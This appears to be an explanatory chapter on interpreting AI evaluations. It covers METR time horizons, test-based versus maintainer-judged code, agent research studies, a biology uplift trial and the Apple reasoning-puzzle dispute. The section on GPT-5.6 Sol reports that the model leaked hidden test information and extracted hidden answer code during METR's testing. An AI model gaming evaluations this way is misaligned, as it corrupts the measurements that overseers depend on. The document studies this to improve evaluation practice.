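Opus 4.5's success rate falls unusually slowly as tasks get longer. The 50% horizons that Kwa and colleagues measured were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, but for Opus 4.5 the ratio is nearly 11. The model therefore fails at one-hour tasks more often, and finishes sixteen-hour tasks more often, than someone might expect from hearing that its horizon is "almost five hours."

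The estimate is also imprecise. METR (2026) gives the 50% horizon a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the slope stays the same, the chance of success on an eight-hour task could be from about 30% to 63%. The estimate depends on the choice of tasks too. METR (2026) reported that when it enlarged its task set in January 2026, the estimate rose by 11% for Opus 4.5 and by 55% for GPT-5.

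A 50% average success rate could mean that a model always solves half the tasks or that it solves each task half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a pattern between the two. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

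This pattern affects how much retrying helps. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every such task, it would solve nearly all of them at least once in ten attempts, but almost none of them all ten times. With the actual pattern, it would solve about two-thirds of the tasks at least once and about a third every time, assuming even odds on the mixed ones. So the model is more dependable on some tasks than the 50% figure suggests, and retrying seems unlikely to help on others.

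### Is 50% too low a bar?

In May 2026, METR's chart showed a 50% horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that 50% is a low and arbitrary bar. He agreed that Mythos was very good at coding compared with earlier models, but argued that generative AI's main weakness is its unreliability, which a 50% horizon does not address. He added that METR's tasks would look much less saturated if it required 80% or 95% success.

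METR agrees with part of this. It had written in January that a horizon of a given length does not mean that people can hand over all shorter tasks to an AI, because some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more. It also publishes an 80% horizon. But it says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

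Extending the existing curve doesn't give a meaningful 99% horizon. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives about seven seconds, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, which has only two adjustable parameters and can't fit the easiest and hardest tasks separately. The 80% horizon has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

In a March analysis, METR (2026) showed that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. It changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, although it had actually failed some of them. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This happened because the fitted curve became steeper once it no longer had to account for failures on easy tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%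 and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The required success rate matters less for measuring the pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. Marcus has a point about individual models, though. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% but was about level with older models at 80%, so a company that needed dependable help with half-hour tasks had little reason to care about the record.

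AISI uses an 80% success threshold for its cybersecurity tasks, and its results show that a stricter threshold doesn't always leave more room for improvement. With a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which AISI estimates would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI keeps the limit that low partly because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. Six tasks are too few to show near-perfect reliability on eight-hour tasks in general, but they do show that this test had become too easy for the model at 80% as well as at 50%.

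AISI also shows how to word such a result so that readers can see how often the model should succeed and under what conditions. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cybersecurity tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in the test and the model runs in AISI's set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

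In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness.

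| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

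A model's measured success rate can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts a task six times. It cheats four times, and of the two attempts without cheating, one succeeds and one fails. Its success rate is 17% if the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, 50% if she excludes them, and 83% if she counts them as successes.

Counting cheating as failure fits the protocol view of ability, on which a model can do a task only if it does it within the rules. That suits an employer, who can't use a program that passes its tests by reading the answers. But it may understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have done some of those tasks within the rules if it hadn't cheated. Treating all cheating as inability would then be the same mistake as treating all refusals as inability.

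Leaving out the runs where Sol cheated is closer to the conditional view, which counts only the outputs where the model was attempting the task. But if Sol cheated mostly when it was stuck, the remaining runs would come disproportionately from tasks it found manageable, and the estimate would be too high. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. This helps explain the upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

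If cheating counts as success, ability means getting the result the scorer rewards by any means. This could matter to someone who worries about what Sol might do inside a company's computer systems, since finding and extracting hidden code takes skill. But the number of hours no longer measures that skill, because METR's professionals provided times for doing the tasks, not for stealing the answers. If a person could extract the answer to an eight-hour task in 20 minutes, a model that does so has shown that it can do a 20-minute task.

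The counts at either extreme also give a range for how often the model would have succeeded if it had been unable to cheat. In the invented example, the rate is 17% if the model would have failed in all four of those runs and 83% if it would have succeeded in all four. To narrow that range, an evaluator could close the loopholes and run the tasks again. She could also try clearer instructions, since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

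METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. They depend too heavily on which runs METR identifies as cheating and how it treats those runs. The two larger numbers are also far above 16 hours, beyond which METR regards its tasks as unreliable. The usual method gives a number below that limit, but its interval extends to 40 hours.

METR nevertheless judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, so the judgement doesn't depend on choosing one of the three horizons.

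METR's policy is to publish a horizon for a public model once it has an estimate it is confident in. As of 2 September 2026, its list of updates had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. The latest entry was from 8 May, when METR added the early version of Mythos Preview and the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

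## How far does a result reach beyond the tasks tested?

METR's tasks stand for a much larger body of software work, and the same is true of nearly every test. People use a model's success rate on the tested tasks to predict results elsewhere. They may apply it to more tasks of the same kind, to tasks of another kind, or to the work of people who use the model. Statistical theory covers much of the first case, but researchers have to run new studies for the other two.

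### More tasks of the same kind

Suppose the evaluator enlarges her test to 200 faulty programs, and the model repairs 140 of them, or 70%. Another 200 programs would probably have given a slightly different score. This variation is sampling error, and its usual measure is the standard error, which for a success rate p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so her result is 70% give or take 6 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of programs, so she would need 800 programs to halve it.

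The calculation assumes that she drew the programs independently and at random from the task family. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) point out in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that with such a sample she needs no assumptions about how the model works. But Bean and colleagues found in their review of benchmark papers that few evaluators have such a sample.

If the evaluator made her 200 programs by writing 40 and producing five variants of each, the model may pass or fail all five variants together. If it does, she has only 40 independent results, and the margin of error is about 14 points instead of 6.

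A biased choice of tasks is harder to correct than a small sample. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks from two open-source projects, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR had kept only tasks for which a human developer had written tests, and it notes that these may be more clearly defined than most. The margin of error doesn't include this possible bias, and adding more tasks chosen in the same way wouldn't remove it.

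### Many environments at once

A company may need to know how well a model repairs programs for hospitals, for banks and for games studios, and an overall average doesn't show this. Wu and colleagues study how many tests it takes to answer such a question. They define a capability as a summary of a model's scored responses over a whole task family, such as the error rate in each environment or only the error rate in the worst one. On this definition, "can repair software" is incomplete without specifying which tasks it covers and how to summarise the responses. The capability depends on the model and the task family, not on which tests an evaluator uses to estimate it.

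If m environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow at least in proportion to m/ε², where ε is the error the evaluator will accept. Results from hospital programs can't replace results from bank programs, because the model might be good at one and bad at the other. For a margin of 5 points, about 385 tests are enough for one environment, so 20 environments need roughly 7,700. An evaluator who only wants to know about the worst environment still needs that many, because any of the 20 could be the worst.

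The evaluator can do much better when the environments overlap. Suppose that 75% of faults in hospital programs concern dates and 25% concern files, while in bank programs the proportions are reversed. She tests the model on a common pool, half date faults and half file faults, and it repairs 80% of the date faults and 40% of the file faults. To estimate its success in hospitals, she multiplies each result on a date fault by 1.5 and each result on a file fault by 0.5, then averages:

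½ × 1.5 × 80% + ½ × 0.5 × 40% = 70%

With the weights swapped, the same results give 50% for banks.

Wu and colleagues measure how well a single pool can serve all the environments with a quantity called the χ²-radius, V. For each environment, they take the squared difference between every weight and 1, and average it over the pool. V is the result for the worst-served environment when the pool is as good as possible. The number of tests they need is then at most proportional to

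(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²

where δ is the accepted chance that at least one estimate misses its margin. In the example, both weights differ from 1 by 0.5, so V is 0.25 and 1 + V is 1.25. For 20 environments with nothing in common, 1 + V is 20. If V stays the same and δ is 5%, going from 20 environments to 400 increases the number of tests by only half.

The theory assumes that the evaluator knows exactly what each environment contains. In practice she may not know what share of a hospital's faults concern dates, and then she can't calculate the weights. No weight can make up for a kind of fault that is missing from the pool. Wu and colleagues also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for many natural ways of choosing tests, but they don't settle whether it is unavoidable for all of them.

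### Rules without exceptions

"This model can add" may mean that the model is nearly always right, or that it is right for every pair of numbers. Random tests give much stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second. A model that gets one addition in a million wrong, among all pairs of whole numbers with up to ten digits, has a 99.9% chance (0.999999^1,000) of passing 1,000 random tests. Yet there are 10^20 such pairs, so it is wrong on 100 trillion of them. An evaluator would need about three million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing a single error. To show by testing alone that a model makes no errors, she would have to try every pair, which would take over three million years at a million pairs a second.

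Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't solve the problem in general. Wu and colleagues prove this for an evaluator who sees only a model's answers and wants to estimate how many inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two models the evaluator tests. One is always right, and the other is wrong only on a block of W consecutive inputs, placed at random among N possible inputs. If the evaluator tries T inputs, the chance that any of them falls in the block is at most T × W/N.

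When that chance is 25% or less, she will usually see only correct answers, whichever model she has, and must then give the same estimate for both. If her estimate may be off by at most M and the block contains 2M + 1 inputs, no estimate is close enough for both models, so she fails at least three times in eight. Adapting her questions to earlier answers doesn't help, because both models give the same answers until she asks about an input in the block. The faulty model is also simple to build, since it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input is between two numbers.

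The proof concerns simple logical circuits. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but don't prove them, and a worst-case theorem doesn't show that trained language models actually have errors hidden in this way. Knowing a model's structure can also let an evaluator detect errors with few tests. Suppose she knows that the model computes a parity function, which determines whether the number of ones among certain binary digits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a model that computes the wrong one has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests. But she has to know beforehand that the model computes a parity function, perhaps from examining its internals.

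The weaker claim is enough for most purposes. By the rule of three, 1,000 passes in a row support the claim that the model gets at least 99.7% of such additions right. A firm that does 1,000 random additions a day with the imaginary model would see an error about once in three years. But if the errors all occur in sums with long chains of carrying, a firm that does many such sums would see errors much more often.

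### From passing tests to acceptable code

A coding benchmark can also mislead when its tasks are exactly the ones a user cares about, because the user may want more than the tests check. In its 2025 study, METR had staff review 15 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's submissions and compared their findings with the test results. None of the submissions was good enough for the project to accept without changes, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and in one the main function was still wrong.

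The model's work still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four submissions that passed, while the tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. The projects have unusually strict standards, so a small company might have accepted more of the submissions.

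METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a larger and better-controlled study. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code, which its maintainers accept or reject. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models, covering 95 problems. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

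The reviewers also judged 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of that figure, so a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. On this scale, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated test score. Even after this adjustment for inconsistent reviewing, the reviewers would have refused roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

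Much of the gap is due to the scorer, but what the result shows also depends on why changes were refused. Some changes did not fix the reported fault, or fixed it and broke other code. These failed repairs had passed the tests, so the score overstated the models' ability to repair software. Other changes worked but were too long or did not follow the project's style. They show that a model can repair the fault, but not that it produces code a project would accept.

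METR doesn't claim that the models can't satisfy maintainers. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. An evaluator could test this by giving the model the maintainers' comments and letting it try again.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI found that the tests reject some valid solutions. But when METR checked 31 failed changes across 27 problems, it found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem.

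Time horizons depend heavily on whether tests or maintainers are used to grade the work. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, the 50% horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. Both figures are uncertain because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths. The evidence that maintainers' acceptance rates improve more slowly than test scores is weak. The difference was 9.6 points a year over all five models, but smaller and not statistically significant among those that had set records when released. The study therefore can't show how large the gap is for the models of late 2026.

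### From engineering to research

Many benchmarks of AI research set a fixed target, such as training a small model to score as high as possible on a test, but in much research the researcher has to decide what would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do this more open-ended work. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then graded its work.

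One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, separate credit for computing hardware, and full web access. The authors gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the paper on tables 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

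The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistical matters, such as a bug in the harness. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this before the runs, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents also began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' early ones, but dropped them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had been looking for did not exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

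Another AI model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

The gap seems to come partly from the choice of tasks. Engineering benchmarks measure skills that the agents had, but open-ended research also requires judging when the evidence is good enough and when to abandon an idea. The graders may also have been biased, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The AI reviewer raised many of the same objections, which makes bias less likely. But it rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good paper.

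Kirgis and colleagues also did not compare the agents with people working under the same limits. The original authors had spent months on their papers and used far more computing power. The agents' papers fell well short of the conference's standard, but the study does not show that a person would have done better in six days.

The sample is also very small. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, two failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The low grades are more informative than a count of failures, because neither paper came close to acceptance, but they don't show how agents would do on other research questions.

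The harness could have been at fault too. A bug forced it to restart the agent's session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and the agent lost some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, to repeat the question about tables. Sol used more realistic data, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It also managed its budget badly, but in the opposite way, by spending the $3,000 in just over two days. This makes the original harness a less likely explanation, although the team spent less time refining the second one.

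The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or became fixed on an early conclusion. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted its results. The researchers couldn't test Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

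### What people can do with a model

In all these studies a model did the task alone. When a person works with a model's help, the result also depends on what the person asks, whether she notices mistakes and what she can already do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models.

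The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without written procedures, on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

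| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant, and that row leaves out people who stopped coming. After the trial, Hong and colleagues analyzed the results from all the tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore also compatible with no effect or with a reduction of about a quarter. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, which suggests that the models helped people make progress even when they didn't finish.

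The finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the groups performed alike. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Language models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks before the trial, yet they gave participants only a modest benefit. The scoring is unlikely to explain this gap because the assessors used physical measurements, although a pass mark does hide partial progress. Part of the gap reflects the models' limited ability, since they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials when participants asked for help with assembling DNA.

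The users probably contributed as well. Benchmark questions come from experts, who know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, whereas a novice may follow it. About 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells partly requires looking at them. Yet people who used the models more weren't significantly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone may not have helped.

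The tasks differ too, because a benchmark with written answers doesn't test manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. The trial can't separate these causes. A follow-up could give some novices answers that experts had checked. If those novices did much better, wrong answers would be a major obstacle. If they didn't, the manual work would be the greater difficulty.

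The trial also doesn't show what later models can do for novices. Most of it took place before GPT-5 was available, and participants had only four hours of training in using models. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, specialised tools may help further, and users may get better at prompting. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk from leading models, which matters if a developer cites the trial in a safety report.

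Research on programmers shows how quickly such a finding can become outdated. METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the original study took 18% less time with later tools, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, but METR thinks the tools of late 2025 probably did speed developers up. It says the gain could be much larger among the developers and tasks that selection effects kept out of the experiment.

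Higher benchmark scores alone wouldn't show that models now help novices more in a laboratory, since models with strong scores in 2025 gave only a modest benefit. If the main obstacle is a lack of manual skill, improvements in a model's written answers may help little. Finding out requires another trial with current models, probably a bigger one. If about 6.6% of people succeed without a model, a trial needs more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

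## Why do researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same results?

Two readers could both cite the biology trial's numbers correctly, one to argue that language models barely help novices and the other to argue that they help at nearly every step. Two older disputes show more clearly how such disagreements arise, because researchers have since published replies and new tests. One began in June 2025 with a paper from Apple about reasoning models and puzzles, and the other in 2022 with a paper about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. The models in both disputes are now out of date, but the arguments apply equally to newer ones.

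### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) asked whether reasoning models can solve problems in a general way. They distrusted mathematics benchmarks, partly because models scored lower on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, while people scored higher. This suggests that the models had seen the 2024 questions in training. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that an evaluator can make bigger without changing the rules.

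| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row by sliding or jumping forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
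| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to n |

Each model made 25 attempts at each size, without tools. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. These models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included an illegal move.

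On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, every model's success rate fell to nearly zero, which happened at about eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them an algorithm for the puzzle did not help.

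The number of moves did not explain which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. But it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and went wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalise beyond a certain complexity, and that current methods may face fundamental barriers. They acknowledged that puzzles are a narrow sample of reasoning.

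### Lawsen's reply and Apple's answers

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen blamed the test for most of the failures. The clearest example was River Crossing, which has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. A model that correctly said so would have scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but replied that the models had mostly failed on solvable puzzles too, from three pairs onwards.

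Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. At about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens, and the one for 13 takes 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the final list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. The revised reply suggests instead that models choose to stop early, and cites an output in which a model said it would stop to keep its answer short. That may explain some failures, but not why the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, because a model that cuts its answer short has no reason to make an illegal move.

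Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Writing out the 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens. The models usually produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate. Lawsen took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was intact. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data. They compared their ban on tools to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand to show whether they understand the method.

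Both sides are partly right about the program. It shows that the models can supply a correct method, perhaps from memory, but Apple's results show that they can't reliably carry one out over hundreds of moves.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of solving n disks in the minimum number of moves is then

P(solved) = p^(2^n − 1)

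A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 10 disks takes 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99.9% of moves right solves it about 36% of the time. With 12 disks, the puzzle takes 4,095 moves, and the same model solves it less than 2% of the time. A model that got 99.99% of moves right would solve the 10-disk puzzle about 90% of the time and the 12-disk puzzle about 66% of the time.

A constant, independent chance of error on each move can't fully explain Apple's results, though. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks 95% of the time, it was right on about 99.8% of moves and, at that rate, should have solved eight disks about 66% of the time. It hardly ever did, so its accuracy on each move must have fallen as the puzzle grew.

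Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also report that the simple formula fits poorly. They suggest that a model gives a little weight to irrelevant parts of the text before it, that these small errors often push in the same direction, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the output can go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

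P(correct) = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. Because the length is squared, accuracy stays high on short tasks and then drops quickly. The table applies both formulas to whole puzzles, taking c as the number of moves and starting from 95% at five disks.

| Disks | Moves | Solved, with constant independent errors | Solved, with accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
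| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

These figures are only an illustration, but the last column looks much like the collapse Apple reported. A model can produce that pattern without changing its method.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a rule for choosing the next disk. The rule was to write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12 is 1100, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed, and the decline fitted the formula. On ordinary addition, the formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results at all until the prompt made the model use one fixed method. A curve with two adjustable numbers can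 fit many patterns, so these results support the explanation that errors accumulate but do not prove it.

The two teams got essentially the same result but interpreted it in opposite ways. Shojaee and colleagues found that the models' accuracy still collapses when they are given an algorithm, and concluded that the models are poor at following logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that reasoning is not the problem, because a model that has been given the rule has nothing left to work out. The teams disagree about whether reasoning includes carrying out a known procedure without mistakes.

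Apple's evidence on this point is weaker for Checker Jumping than for the Tower of Hanoi. The algorithm in the Checker Jumping prompt tries moves and backtracks when they fail, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

### What later tests found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on the Tower of Hanoi, requesting only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The paper attributes this partly to limits of cognition. But solving eight disks still takes 255 correct moves in a row, however few are requested at a time, and even at 99% accuracy on each move, the model would manage that only about 8% of the time.

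The results for River Crossing were very different. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, where the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. The hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions. So Apple's River Crossing results don't apply to reasoning models in general.

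A system built around a model can also avoid the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes one that solved the puzzle with at least 20 disks, making more than a million moves without a mistake. The system handles each move separately and chooses among repeated answers by vote. A model working alone would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of doing the same.

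Voting reduces errors only if the model is usually right. Suppose a move has one plausible wrong answer, and the system accepts whichever answer first leads by three votes. Voting then cuts an 8% error rate to about 0.07%, but raises a 60% error rate to about 77%.

Both situations occur in practice. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the best strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and measured the errors at every step. On the Tower of Hanoi, with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini erred at most 8% of the time on any step. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with 15 checkers of each colour.

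Yet GPT-5.2 could get through some of those hard steps if it started from an easier position a few moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé therefore had models predict eight moves ahead and combined the overlapping predictions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 323-move puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour in 80% of runs, but it never solved it when it had to work out each move in isolation. Different models also struggled with different steps, which suggests that the steps are not hard in themselves. GPT-5.2 ran at low reasoning effort and is well behind GPT-6 Astra, so the puzzle sizes at which it failed are a poor guide to what current models can do.

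*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found a similar pattern in a simpler task. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding them, but failed when they had to do both while keeping a running total. Executing a task is therefore harder than copying out a known answer, because the model must keep track of a changing situation.

The best explanation depends on the puzzle. The failures on River Crossing with six or more pairs came from a fault in the test. The failures on Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks look mostly like failures of execution, since models have learned the method and still fail when given it. River Crossing with three pairs provides the strongest evidence of a failure of reasoning, because the answer is only 11 moves long and small errors have little room to build up. But that conclusion covers only the models Apple tested, and Gemini 2.5 Pro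 is a counterexample to any broader claim.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. On one test of simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

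A model's failure can mislead researchers about its cause. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and no major change in design, later beat chance on the same task.

In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might come from the scoring. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, they found sharp jumps with all-or-nothing scores such as exact match, which requires every token of an answer to be right, and smooth curves with measures of individual tokens. The arithmetic is the same as for the Tower of Hanoi, except that the length now stays fixed while accuracy improves. If an answer has ten tokens and each is right with probability p, independently of the others,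 then

P(exact match) = p^10

| Chance that each token is right | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 70% adds less than three points to the score, while raising it from 70% to 90% adds 32. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. A model with 60% per-token accuracy is more likely than not to score zero on 100 questions, which would hide its progress.

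Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six of their tasks, smaller models gave the right answers gradually more probability as model size increased, while their scores stayed flat. But they thought all-or-nothing scoring was an incomplete explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only picks an option and errors can't compound over a long answer.

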